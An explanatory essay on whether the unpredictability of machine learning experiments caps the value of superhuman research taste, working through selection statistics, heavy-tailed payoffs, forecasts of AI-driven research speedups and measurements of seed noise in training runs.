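# Does the unpredictability of machine learning experiments limit the value of superhuman research taste?

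## What research taste is and what could limit it

Research taste is skill at proposing, choosing, designing and interpreting experiments so that each one yields more progress. Every experimental science has some notion of it. In machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds AI systems by training them on data, people have begun to measure and forecast it because AI systems now do part of the research. Some forecasts of very fast AI progress assume that these systems could develop far better research taste than the best human researchers. Whether this is possible depends a good deal on how well anyone can predict an experiment's result before running it.

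### One cycle of research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of research taste in AI models, gives an example task in which a researcher has about 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of uncleaned web text in nine languages. She must pick 500 million of them to train a small language model, and her score is the model's average error at predicting good-quality text across the nine languages.

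A sensible first experiment gives each language an equal share and filters nothing. The pool of text holds only 12 million tokens of Zulu, so the Zulu has to repeat more than four times to fill its share. The researcher trains the model and records its error for each language as a baseline. She could then strip out the menus and cookie notices, cut back the repeated Zulu, save the cleanest pages for the end of training, or try any number of other things. The experiments she could run next are her candidate pool. She has only 40 hours on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, so she can't run them all. She picks one, runs it, reads the result and picks again.

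She needs taste wherever she has to use her judgement. She has to think of the cookie notices, guess that they matter more than the Zulu, and design a run that changes one without changing the other. Then, when the error falls slightly, she has to work out whether the filter helped or whether the old recipe would have done just as well with a different random start.

Definitions of research taste differ in scope. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) divides taste into a strategic part, choosing which problem to work on, and a tactical part, choosing how to approach it. Jaffe and Sherburn give everyone the same problem, so they measure only the tactical part.

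Research taste is separate from coding skill, at least in principle. In TasteVal, the model on test only describes its experiments, and a second AI model, the same one for every participant including the human experts, writes and runs the code. When Jaffe and Sherburn let one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, do both jobs, it did about as well as it had with the work divided. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had two large language models (LLMs) each write the code for the same 66 ideas, and 58 of the ideas scored nearly the same whichever model wrote the code. In one kind of failure among the exceptions, a model set itself a time limit, stopped before training had finished and fell back on a trivial answer, which can make a good idea look like a bad one.

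Throughput, the number of experiments a team runs in a given time, is also separate from taste. Suppose a lab runs 100 experiments a month and 10% of them give useful results. That 10% is its hit rate. The lab could go from ten useful results a month to twenty by doubling either its throughput or its hit rate, and the two improvements are equally good if all useful results are equally valuable. Jaffe and Sherburn base their measure on this equivalence. By their measure, a researcher who needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score that took the expert 40 has twice the expert's taste. The equivalence is rough because halving the hours differs from adding a second chip. A long sequence of experiments gives more chances to learn from one result before choosing the next.

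### When coding stops being the slow part

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) describes a typical month at a leading AI company. Most of the computing power goes into one big training run. The teams share the rest, and each does about one small training run a week, with tiny runs in between to catch bugs. Ideas that work at small scale move on to larger runs. The chips rarely sit idle because one team's experiment runs while another team writes code.

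If AI systems took over the coding and did it a hundred times faster, every team would have its next experiment ready almost at once. But the chips would already be busy, and a training run would take as long as before. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that progress in AI software would go about five times faster, mostly because labs would stretch their computing power further. They could give all of it to the most important team for a while, run smaller experiments where those are enough, and find bugs before a run instead of after it. The figure of five is uncertain, but it is much harder to dispute that a lab with fast coding and a fixed supply of chips can speed up only by getting more out of each experiment, and a large part of that is taste. Anthropic gives a similar reason for testing how well models judge research proposals: some proposals matter far more than others, and a poor initial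 direction can waste a lot of time and resources.

### Two positions and three claims

On one view, AI systems will soon reach the limit of what anyone can predict about machine learning experiments. A training run depends partly on chance, such as the random numbers the model starts from. When Jaffe and Sherburn re-ran 24 experiments nine times each with fresh random starts, the scores varied, and greater intelligence does not help anyone predict that kind of variation. A training run is also a long and complicated calculation, in which a small change may have effects that nobody can work out in advance. The best researchers may already be close to the limit, in which case an AI with far better research taste would choose experiments about as well as they do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).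 They think that many tasks have a high "irreducible error" and that human performance is already close to it. The two areas they name are forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests, so applying their argument to training runs requires separate evidence.

The opposing view is that most surprises in research surprise only people who don't yet understand the system. For example, a new method may fail because it clashes with something else in the model, and a researcher who knew about the clash would have skipped the experiment. On this view, such understanding can keep growing. Its defenders point out that researchers already differ widely. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends, all current or former staff of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best person, compared with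 everyone being as good as its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, including a factor of 3.25 from choosing experiments. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, an online post, adds that the best researchers show no sign of nearing a limit, and that the causes of the differences between people are minor. If minor causes make so large a difference, bigger ones might make a much larger one. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the best possible chooser of experiments would get at least 1,000 times as much progress per experiment as the best human, but eight people's guesses and the absence of a visible limit are weak evidence for so large a number.

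Scott Alexander discusses the same dispute about forecasting world events in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026). A 2010 study that Daniel Reeves co-wrote found that prediction markets, where people bet on events, beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on cinema takings, which seems to suggest a ceiling on forecasting skill. Alexander replies that sport is a poor guide to anything else because leagues work hard to keep games unpredictable, with salary caps and drafts that even out the teams. Nobody deliberately makes machine learning experiments unpredictable, but researchers have little reason to run an experiment whose result they already know. The experiments they do run are therefore hard for them to predict, though not necessarily for everyone.

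People on both sides tend to treat three claims as one: that research taste has a limit, that this limit is near the level of the best human researchers, and that it is low enough to slow AI progress.

Few people doubt that a limit exists. Alexander points out that even a perfect forecaster could not answer every question about quantum events, and even the best human forecaster has bad days, so the maximum is somewhere between the human level and perfection. The open question is how far above the human level it is. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* questions the common assumption that there is ample room above humans in virtually every domain, but grants that it would be a bit suspicious if humans happened to be close to the maximum.

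Evidence that chance plays some part in experiments does not show that the limit on the value of research taste is near the level of the best humans. If a perfect chooser of experiments would get five times as much progress from each one as the best human does, there would still be a limit, but it would be far above the best human's level.

A fivefold limit on the gain from taste would invalidate a forecast of AI progress that needs a thousandfold gain, but not one that needs a threefold gain. With enough new chips, AI research could speed up even if taste could not improve further. A gain that looks small can also be worth having. Alexander's rough estimates are that, for an event that is in fact going to happen, the best possible AI forecaster would move a market from 50% to between 54% and 62% on average, and he says he would be very excited to have it.

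### Ten candidate experiments

Turning these claims into a number takes a little statistics, which ten invented experiments are enough to introduce. Suppose a researcher has ten ideas for reducing the computing power a model needs to reach a given score. Before running any experiments, she predicts the percentage saving from each idea. The table compares her predictions with the savings the experiments would produce if she ran all ten, which she could not do in practice. A negative figure means that the change increases the computing power needed.

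| Experiment | Predicted saving (%) | Actual saving (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 1 |
| F | 1 | −1 |
| G | 0 | 2 |
| H | −1 | 1 |
| I | −1 | −1 |
| J | −2 | −2 |

The actual savings average 1%, which is what she would get, on average, by picking at random. Whether she can do better depends first on how much the experiments differ. The usual measure of this is the variance, which is the average of the squared distances from the average saving. Experiment B is 4 points above the average and contributes 16, J is 3 points below and contributes 9, and the squares for all the experiments add up to 40, so the variance is 4. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 2 points, and it gives a typical distance from the average in the original units. It also helps in comparing scores on different scales. Bansal and colleagues,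 whose tasks ranged from predicting taxi fares to identifying dog breeds, divided every change in score by the standard deviation of the changes on the same task so that they could pool the results.

Correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers move together. To calculate it, we multiply each prediction's difference from the average prediction by the corresponding saving's difference from the average saving. For A this is 4 times 2, or 8. For G it is −1 times 1, because she expected less than average from G and got more. The ten products average 2.8. Dividing that by both standard deviations, which are each 2, gives a correlation of 0.7. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions and savings lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 would mean that they have no straight-line relationship. The selection correlation, or *r*, is the correlation between the predicted and actual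 payoffs of candidate experiments. Doubling all her predictions would not change it, which is reasonable because she would still choose the same experiment.

If she can run only one experiment, she runs A and saves 3%. The best experiment, B, would have saved 5%, and a random pick would save 1% on average, so she has captured half of the possible gain over a random pick. She was a little unlucky, because a chooser like her should average about 70% over many such lists. That figure comes from a simple bell-curve model that Bansal and colleagues use, in which the top-ranked idea captures, on average, a share of the best idea's gain equal to the correlation.

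Squaring the correlation gives 0.49, the share of the variance in savings that a straight line through her predictions accounts for. The dispute is about what makes up the other 0.51, which she failed to foresee. For example, she expected F to save 1%, but it would have lost 1%. Another run of F with a different random start might have saved 1%, in which case she could not have predicted the loss. Or F might lose 1% every time for a reason that somebody could find, and the correlation would still be 0.7.

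An estimate of the limit therefore has to bring in more than a correlation. It goes in this order:

1. Calculate how much progress a better chooser adds, given the size of the candidate pool, the spread of the payoffs and the selection correlation.
2. Separate chance from ignorance in the results that people fail to foresee.
3. Look at how well people and AI models predict results in actual tests, allowing for errors in the recorded answers.
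4. Judge how far better understanding could raise the share of the variation that a chooser can foresee.
5. Add what taste contributes apart from picking winners, such as thinking of better candidates and learning more from each result.
6. Put the resulting headroom into a forecast of AI progress and see how much the forecast moves.

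## Calculating how much better selection can add

### The limit on hits

The simplest limit on the value of taste is that the hit rate cannot exceed 100%, regardless of why experiments fail. If the best human researchers succeed with 20% of their experiments, a perfect chooser would get five times as many successes from the same number of experiments. If they already succeed with half, it would get only twice as many.

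Progress also depends on the size of the hits. Suppose the best humans run 100 experiments a year, and 20 of these each cut the computing power needed for training by about 1%. A chooser whose 100 experiments were all hits of that size would make five times as much progress, which is the most it could gain from a higher hit rate alone. If its hits averaged 3%, it would make roughly 15 times as much progress as the humans.

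Kokotajlo and Lifland count by value because, in their forecast, choosing experiments that are *N* times as valuable makes progress *N* times as fast. Jaffe and Sherburn measure saved computing power instead of counting hits, and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 times the best human attempts. A limit on the number of hits doesn't directly limit a ratio like that, so an estimate of the room for improvement has to include the value of each hit.

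### What the top prediction is worth

A standard model of selection does this. A researcher has *n* candidate experiments, predicts the payoff of each and runs the one with the highest prediction. Her expected gain over a random pick is

gain = *r* × σ × *m*(*n*)

where *r* is the selection correlation, σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs, and *m*(*n*) is the average value of the largest of *n* random draws from a standard bell curve, one with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

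The formula follows from measuring each prediction in standard deviations from the average prediction. On this scale, the highest of the *n* predictions is *m*(*n*) on average. If predictions and payoffs both follow bell curves and have a straight-line relationship, an experiment whose prediction is one standard deviation above average will have a payoff *r* standard deviations above average, on average. The chosen experiment's payoff should therefore be *r* × *m*(*n*) standard deviations above that of a random pick, on average, and multiplying by σ converts this to percentage points.

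*m*(*n*) has no exact formula, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an online guide, compares a dozen ways to compute it. The value is 1.54 for 10 candidates and 2.51 for 100. For 1,000 it is 3.24, according to a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář et al., 2024) that covers pools of up to 100 million. Going from 10 candidates to 100 adds almost a full standard deviation, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds about three quarters of one.

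The researcher with ten ideas for saving computing power made predictions that had a correlation of 0.7 with the actual payoffs, which had a standard deviation of 2 points. Her expected gain over a random pick is 0.7 × 2 × 1.54, or about 2.2 points, so her top pick would save about 3.2% on average, compared with 1% for a random pick. With perfect predictions, it would save about 4.1%.

Animal and plant breeders have long used the same equation. Walsh's (2016) lecture notes give the response to selection as the product of its intensity, its accuracy and the spread of genetic values. Accuracy is a correlation, as *r* is here. Intensity corresponds to *m*(*n*), but also covers keeping several animals, just as a lab may run several experiments. The ten highest predictions out of 100 average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 for the single highest. A lab that could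 run all 100 experiments would gain nothing from choosing among them, except perhaps by running them in a better order. Taste in choosing experiments is therefore worth most when a lab has many more ideas than it has the computing power to test.

The model assumes that the candidates are unrelated, which may not be true of real candidate pools. If half the variance in payoffs comes from something all the candidates share, such as a flawed dataset, then choosing among them can exploit only the other half, and the σ in the formula is about 30% smaller. The model also assumes that predictions are equally good at the top of the list and in the middle, which may not be true either. *Beyond the Score*, a paper on using computers to screen possible drugs, makes a related criticism of its field. Chemists can test only a few compounds, so overall accuracy scores matter less to them than whether those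 few include compounds that work.

The researcher usually won't pick the best candidate, but the model doesn't require her to, and she may choose very well even if she never does. According to simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the correlation has to be about 0.78 for the candidate with the highest prediction to have an even chance of being the best of ten, and about 0.91 for the best of 100.

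### The largest possible correlation

The maximum *r* depends on how much of the variation in payoffs is predictable. Suppose each payoff is the sum of a part that someone could foresee and an unrelated part that nobody could. The predictable share is the fraction of the variance that comes from the foreseeable part. The best possible predictor would predict the foreseeable part exactly and the rest not at all, so its correlation with the actual payoffs, the maximum *r*, would be the square root of the predictable share.

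If the payoff has variance σ² and a share *p* of that variance is predictable, the predictable part has variance *p*σ². Its covariance with the whole payoff (the average product of their distances from their averages) is also *p*σ², because the unpredictable part is uncorrelated with it. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, √*p* × σ and σ, gives a correlation of √*p*.

Breeders know this result too. Walsh shows that the correlation between an animal's genetic value and the trait it displays is the square root of the trait's heritability, so a heritability of 0.25 gives a correlation of 0.5.

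Suppose the predictable share in machine learning experiments is 25%, an invented figure, and the best human's selection correlation is 0.3. The limit on *r* is then 0.5. Both choosers face the same pool, so σ and *m*(*n*) are the same for both and cancel out. The best possible chooser's gain over random choice is therefore 0.5/0.3, or 1.67 times the human's. If the predictable share is low and humans already choose fairly well, the limit on further improvement is quite tight.

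The best possible gain is proportional to the square root of the predictable share of the variance, so noise reduces it less than people might expect. When 75% of the variance is unpredictable, the best possible gain falls by only half. Even a predictable share of 1% allows a correlation of 0.1. The same square root limits the gain from better prediction. The human with a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variance, and a chooser who accounted for 25%, nearly three times as much, would raise the gain by two thirds.

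The figure of 1.67 is a ratio of gains over random choice, not of total progress. Suppose again that ten candidates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and an average saving of 1%. The human at 0.3 saves about 1.9% and the chooser at 0.5 saves about 2.5%, which is 1.3 times as much. If the average saving were instead −0.5%, they would save about 0.4% and 1.0%, a ratio of about 2.5. Interpreting a limit of this kind therefore requires knowing the average result of a random pick, which is usually unknown because researchers rarely pick at random.

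### Better predictions or more candidates

A chooser can also gain by considering more experiments, but in this model it takes many more candidates to match an improvement in accuracy. With ten candidates, raising *r* from 0.3 to 0.5 helps as much as raising *m*(*n*) from 1.54 to 2.57, which takes a pool of about 120. A larger pool has to grow by a larger factor. By Balakrishnan and colleagues' formula, a researcher who already has 100 candidates would need about 40,000 to match the same improvement in *r*.

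Scannell and Bosley found much the same thing in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), which applied a model of this kind to drug discovery. They wanted to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, although drug companies had become far better at making and testing compounds. In their model, each candidate drug has two correlated scores, one on a laboratory test and one for how well it would do in patients. The company takes forward only candidates whose laboratory score is above some threshold. Scannell and Bosley calculated the hit rate, which is the share of those candidates that would do well enough in patients.

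They did this for pools in which one candidate in 100 is good enough and pools in which one in 100,000 is. Over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 improved the hit rate more than screening ten times as many candidates. When the correlation was very low, screening thousands of times as many hardly helped, because a company with a misleading test just finds more compounds that do well on that test.

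Combining several mediocre tests did not fully make up for their lower accuracy. Scannell and Bosley considered cases where a tenth of the candidates are good enough and each test passes only its top tenth. One test with a correlation of 0.9 needed 14 candidates for every good one it found. Two tests needed 33 when all the correlations were 0.7, and three tests needed 70 when they were all 0.6. An AI lab's small training runs are tests of this kind, so it matters how closely their results correlate with results at full scale.

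These results come from a model, not from drug companies' records. Scannell and Bosley only hypothesize that costs rose because the average quality of the tests fell as researchers used up the diseases that had good ones. But the arithmetic also applies to machine learning. An AI system that can list 10,000 ideas for every ten a human lists will gain much less from them if it can't tell which are good.

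### When a few experiments produce most of the progress

The bell curve has thin tails, meaning that very large values are extremely rare. Research payoffs may have heavier tails. *Extremes, Outliers, and GOATs* explains one way heavier tails arise. When many random factors multiply together, the result tends to follow a lognormal distribution, one whose logarithms follow a bell curve. For example, the heaviest person ever reliably measured weighed almost eight times the current American average, while nobody has been close to eight times the average height.

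There is some reason to expect the same of experiments. The value of a new training method might be the size of the improvement multiplied by the share of the company's models that can use it and by the fraction of the improvement that survives at larger scale. This account is plausible but isn't based on measurement. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that research taste appears to be heavy-tailed, but they mean differences between people, which don't imply that the payoffs of experiments are heavy-tailed too.

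Suppose, though, that the payoffs are lognormal with a log spread (the standard deviation of their natural logarithms) of 1.5. An experiment one standard deviation above the median on the log scale then has about 4.5 times the median payoff, and an experiment two standard deviations above has about 20 times the median payoff. The best tenth of the experiments account for about 59% of the total payoff.

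The selection correlation now applies to the logarithms of the predicted and actual payoffs. For a log spread *s*, choosing the top prediction gives roughly

e^(*r* × *s* × *m*(*n*) − *r*² × *s*² / 2)

times as much as a random pick. The first term in the exponent is the gain from the earlier formula, on the log scale. The second is there because a random pick also lands on a jackpot occasionally, and a chooser who resolves more of the uncertainty in advance has less left over to benefit from in this way.

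Selecting from 100 candidates gives a result about 2.8 times as good as a random pick at a correlation of 0.3, 6.4 times at 0.6 and 14 times at 1. These figures assume the top score is always its expected value, 2.51. The top score actually varies from pool to pool, and high top scores raise the average result more than low ones reduce it. Averaging over that variation by numerical integration gives about 2.8, 6.9 and 18.

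Assuming thin tails without checking can make a large difference to the result. On a bell curve, a perfect chooser's gain over random choice would be 3.3 times that of a human with a correlation of 0.3. With these heavy tails, it is about 7 times the human's gain (the extra payoff is worth 13 random picks for the perfect chooser and 1.8 for the human). If only 25% of the variance in the logarithms is predictable, the limit on the gain is about 2.2 times the human's, compared with 1.67 times on a bell curve. Heavy tails raise the limit in both cases, but by much less when prediction is poor.

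A lab could check how payoffs are distributed by listing those of its past experiments and calculating how much of the total came from the best tenth. The list would be biased, because it would contain only experiments that somebody thought worth running, but it would still be better than a distribution chosen for convenience.

The same example shows why the limit on hit rate should not be quoted as a limit on progress. If a hit is any experiment in the top fifth of all candidates, the human with a correlation of 0.3, choosing from 100, would get a hit about 46% of the time, so nobody could have more than about 2.2 times her hit rate. But the perfect chooser makes about five times as much progress as she does (14 divided by 2.8), because its hits are much bigger. The limit on hit rate also depends on how strictly a hit is defined. If only experiments in the top hundredth count, her hit rate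 falls to about 5% and the limit rises to about 20 times, while the limit on progress stays at about five times.

### What a thousandfold gain would require

Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of at least 1,000 times the best human's progress per experiment is far above any of these figures. Whether selection alone could produce that much progress depends heavily on the number of candidates.

A lab can discard a change that makes its models worse, so it is reasonable to count a failed experiment as worth zero, leaving aside the cost of running it. Payoffs are then never negative, so the best of *n* candidates is worth at most *n* times a random pick. This is because the best payoff cannot exceed the sum of all *n* payoffs, and that sum is *n* times the average, which is what a random pick is worth. The limit holds for every distribution, however heavy its tails. The best candidate reaches it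 only when all the others are worthless, as when one idea in ten saves 10% and the other nine save nothing.

So a thousandfold advantage over a random pick takes at least 1,000 candidates. The same advantage over the best human researcher takes more, because the best researcher already beats a random pick. The people Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed put the gap between the best and the median researcher at a factor of 3.25. If that gap came entirely from picking better candidates, and the median researcher picks no worse than random, a thousandfold advantage over the best researcher would take at least 3,250 candidates.

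The chooser would also have to achieve this repeatedly. By the same proof, the best *k* experiments in a pool of *n* are worth on average at most *n*/*k* times as much as a random pick. To run 100 experiments that average 1,000 times the value of a random pick, the chooser would need at least 100,000 candidates. To average 1,000 times the value of the best person's picks, it would need at least 325,000.

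These numbers are minimums, and most distributions require far more. The table uses the lognormal payoffs with a log spread of 1.5 and the simple formula, with the top score fixed at its expected value. Each entry is a multiple of what a random pick would yield.

| Candidates | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 5.1 | 13.5 | 105 |
| 10 billion | 16 | 95 | 5,100 |

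If the best human has a correlation of 0.3, a perfect chooser does 5 times as well as the human with 100 candidates, about 20 times as well with 10,000 and about 310 times as well with 10 billion. With heavy tails, this ratio grows with the size of the pool, whereas in the bell-curve model it was the same for every pool. It grows because accuracy helps more when there are more extreme candidates to find. But a chooser limited to a correlation of 0.5 does only 1.8, 2.7 and 5.8 times as well as the human in the same three pools. Very large multiples therefore require both an enormous pool and outcomes that are almost entirely predictable.

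With lognormal payoffs, 10,000 candidates and a human at 0.3, a wider spread of payoffs would not make the claim true. Once the log spread is above about 2.2, the human already beats a random pick more than tenfold. No one can beat a random pick more than 10,000-fold in a pool of 10,000, so the perfect chooser must be less than 1,000 times as good as the human. With a narrower spread, even a perfect chooser beats a random pick only a few hundredfold.

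Other distributions could be more favourable. If one candidate in 10,000 is a breakthrough, the rest are close to worthless, and the best humans are hardly better than chance at recognising it, then an AI that recognised it every time would come close to the 10,000-fold limit. This is possible, but an argument that relies on it needs evidence for each assumption, including that the breakthrough can be recognised in advance at all. Kokotajlo and Lifland also use "experiment selection" to cover thinking of ideas and interpreting results, so some of their thousandfold gain may come from skills that the selection model leaves out.

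### Lifland's simulation of experiment choice

In early 2024 Lifland wrote a simulation in which research teams choose from a pool of 10,000 experiments. *Pseudocode for the model* sets out its rules. Each experiment has separate times for designing it, designing and writing the software, running it and analysing the results. It also has an expected algorithmic efficiency multiplier, the factor by which it is expected to improve the efficiency of the company's AI software. The program draws all these values from lognormal distributions.

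Ten teams work in parallel, and each can have up to three experiments going at once. When a team is free to start another, it draws *T* experiments at random from the pool, where *T* is its taste. A team with a taste of 50 can choose among 50 experiments, while one with a taste of 1 has to take whatever it draws. The team starts the experiment with the largest multiplier per unit of serial time, which is the time needed for steps that must happen one after another. When the analysis is done, the program multiplies the company's efficiency by the experiment's multiplier. As efficiency rises, AI systems speed up every step except running the experiment.

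The multiplier the team sees when choosing is the one the program applies at the end, so the team knows exactly what it will get. In the selection model, *T* is the number of candidates and *r* is always 1, so better taste consists entirely of looking at more candidates.

This is a reasonable first simplification, but it leaves out how unpredictable experiments are. To include that, the program would need to give each team an estimate of the multiplier that contains some error, let the team choose by the estimate, and then apply the true multiplier. Suppose the gain per unit of time has a log spread of 1.5. Without error, raising *T* from 10 to 1,000 raises the value of the chosen experiment from about 3.3 times that of a random pick to about 42 times. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.3 with the truth, the same change raises it from about 1.8 times to about 3.9 times. So looking at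 a hundred times as many experiments multiplies the value of the chosen one by about 13 without error, but only by about 2 with it.

Prediction error would also make the chosen experiments pay off less than expected, because the estimate at the top of a list is there partly through favourable error. If a team's estimates consist of the true log payoff plus random error, and have a correlation of 0.5 with the truth, then on average only a quarter of the top candidate's apparent advantage on the log scale is real. The shortfall grows with the length of the list. A team that took its estimates at face value would therefore greatly overestimate the benefit of a higher *T*.

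The simulation would then need two numbers to represent taste, one for how many candidates a team considers and one for how well it judges them. An AI system could consider more candidates just by thinking for longer, but irreducible uncertainty would limit how well it could judge them.

Kokotajlo and Lifland say they did not find time to explore the simulation in detail, and their estimate of a thousandfold headroom does not come from it, so treating it as their considered view of how experiments work would be unfair. The simulation also isn't evidence that taste has a high ceiling, because it assumes a chooser with perfect knowledge.

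## Telling chance from ignorance in experimental results

If the researcher with ten ideas ran experiment F once and saw a loss instead of the saving she expected, she couldn't tell from that result whether anyone could have predicted the loss. F's surprise belongs in the predictable share only if someone could have. The square root of that share is the largest possible selection correlation.

### Four reasons a result can surprise people

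She may have been unlucky. Training runs that are identical except for their random starting values and data order give different results, a variation called seed noise. F may have had a poor start. The test may also have contained questions that happened to suit the old recipe. More runs and a longer test would reduce these errors. Neither error changes F's average effect over many runs, which is its value to a lab that adopts it, so bad luck limits only what she can learn from one run.

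F may instead fail every time because it conflicts with the rest of the training recipe in a way she didn't know about. Her ignorance limits how well she can judge the idea, but a chooser with more knowledge would not have that limit.

It is also possible that F's average effect follows from fixed rules but nobody can work it out faster than by training the models. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, and some calculations like this may have no shortcut. Without a shortcut, thinking harder would not help, which limits how well anyone can foresee an idea's value. Runs on small models would help if small models behaved like large ones.

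Finally, she may predict F's result correctly but misjudge its value because of a later discovery. A method that saves memory on very long documents is of little use until another team finds a good way to train models on them, and a rival method may make the first one obsolete a month later. Repeating the experiment would not help her, but she could wait or try to make the later discovery herself.

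| Reason for the surprise | What would reduce it | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Seed noise and measurement error | Repeat runs, longer tests, checks of the code | What one run reveals, not the value of the idea |
| Missing understanding | Study, theory, records of past experiments | How well a particular chooser can foresee an idea's value |
| No shortcut except running | Cheap runs, if they resemble expensive ones | How well anyone can foresee an idea's value |
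| Later discoveries | Waiting, or making the discoveries oneself | How well anyone can foresee an idea's eventual payoff |

The line between chance and ignorance depends on who is predicting. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball* gives the example of a coin toss, which is chance for a person but only missing information for a robot with a high-speed camera. Seed noise is similar in principle, because anyone with the code, the seed and an identical machine can find out how a run will end, apart from tiny numerical differences. But they can only find out by running it, so the noise is still chance for someone who has to decide beforehand.

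### How repeating runs changes the predictable share

Suppose a lab tests many ideas whose true effects on a benchmark score have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. An idea's true effect is the average difference it would make over a very large number of runs. For each idea, the lab trains one model with it and one without, and the noise in the measured difference has a standard deviation of 1.0 points.

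The true effects and the noise are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and the variance of the single results is 0.25 + 1.00 = 1.25. The true effects account for 0.25 of this, or 20%. Even if a researcher knew every true effect exactly, their predictions would therefore have a correlation of only about 0.45 (the square root of 0.20) with the single results.

If the lab averages 16 runs of each comparison, the standard deviation of the noise falls by a factor of four, to 0.25, and its variance falls to 0.0625. The true effects then make up 0.25/0.3125, or 80%, of the variance in the averaged results. (Four runs would give 50%, and 64 would give 94%.) The best possible correlation rises to about 0.89, although neither the ideas nor anyone's understanding of them has changed. A limit inferred from single runs can therefore be an artefact of how few runs the lab made.

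The artefact is most misleading when an analyst compares a correlation from averaged results with the limit for single runs. Suppose the best human's predictions have a correlation of 0.40 with the 16-run averages. If the analyst uses the single-run limit of 0.45, the best possible chooser seems able to gain only 12% more than the human. The correct limit for the averages is 0.89, so the best possible chooser could gain more than twice as much as the human.

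An analyst who uses single results throughout avoids this mistake. Noise then lowers the human's correlation and the best possible correlation by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. The expected gain in points doesn't change either, because noise increases the spread of the measured payoffs by the same factor by which it lowers the correlation.

Noise still slows research. If the ideas have an average effect of zero and one comparison shows a gain of 1.5 points, the lab should expect a true gain of only about 0.3, because real differences between ideas account for 20% of the variance in measured gains. An idea that truly adds 0.5 points will look harmful in about 31% of single comparisons, but in only about 2% of comparisons that average 16 runs with the idea and 16 without. Averaging takes 32 training runs instead of two, and the lab could have used the other 30 to try 15 more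 ideas.

### How much training runs vary

In older work on smaller models, noise was often about as large as the improvements researchers were trying to measure. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, studied five tasks, including recognising objects in small photographs and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source of randomness, they trained with 200 seeds and held the other sources fixed. Changing the data sample moved the scores most. Changing the starting values generally produced less than half as much variance, about the same as changing the data order. The total variation was of the same order of magnitude as the gaps between successive published records.

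Bouthillier and colleagues found that the effect of the data sample was close to what a simple coin-flip model would give for a test with a limited number of questions. This suggests that much of the noise comes from the test and that the trained models may hardly differ. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, checked this by training a small image classifier 60,000 times with the same recipe and different seeds. The test scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best run scored 1.4 points higher than the worst.

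He then split the test photographs into two halves. The quarter of the runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, so they were hardly better models. The spread in scores was almost exactly what he would have got by flipping a separate coin for each photograph, weighted by how often the networks got that photograph wrong. He estimated that the variance in the models' true accuracy was 20 times smaller than the variance in their test scores, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.03 points.

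There were exceptions. In runs a sixteenth as long, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, when coin flips would have produced only 0.22, so some of those models really were better than others. Jordan also found real differences when he fine-tuned BERT-large, an early language model, and when the test data differed in kind from the training data. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower task.)

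Recent measurements on language models suggest that such differences between runs are common. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a fine-tuning project with a 1,000-question test, for which the usual margin of error is 3.4 percentage points either way. Changing only the seed produced roughly twice that much variation. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight-seed tests of models with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly between seeds, even when the data order was the same and only the starting values changed.

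How much scores vary between repeated runs depends heavily on the benchmark. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) ran the last tenth of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training three times, on different data each time. Scores on one test of common sense ranged from 63.1 to 64.8, while the average over ten tests ranged only from 55.5 to 55.7. The three runs shared the first 90% of their training, so complete repeats would probably have varied more.

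*Signal and Noise* (Heineman et al., 2025) made a broader comparison, covering 30 benchmarks and 375 models with 60 million to 32 billion parameters. Small experiments guided decisions more reliably when the benchmark had a high signal-to-noise ratio, meaning that the differences between models' scores were large relative to how much scores varied by chance. Averaging scores over checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, reduced the noise without extra training runs.

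Scoring a model can add noise of its own, because language models usually generate their words partly at random. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine finished models with 20 seeds each. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, scores varied by up to 15%. On a test this short, one more correct answer raises the score by about 3 percentage points. Removing this noise takes relatively little compute, since the models don't need to be retrained.

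Whether noise hides a result depends on the size of the effect. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of cleaning web text by training a 400-million-parameter model on each version with five seeds. The average scores were 0.154 and 0.142, both standard deviations were just under 0.004, and the worst run on the higher-scoring version beat the best run on the other. With these figures, a single run of each would rank them correctly about 99% of the time.

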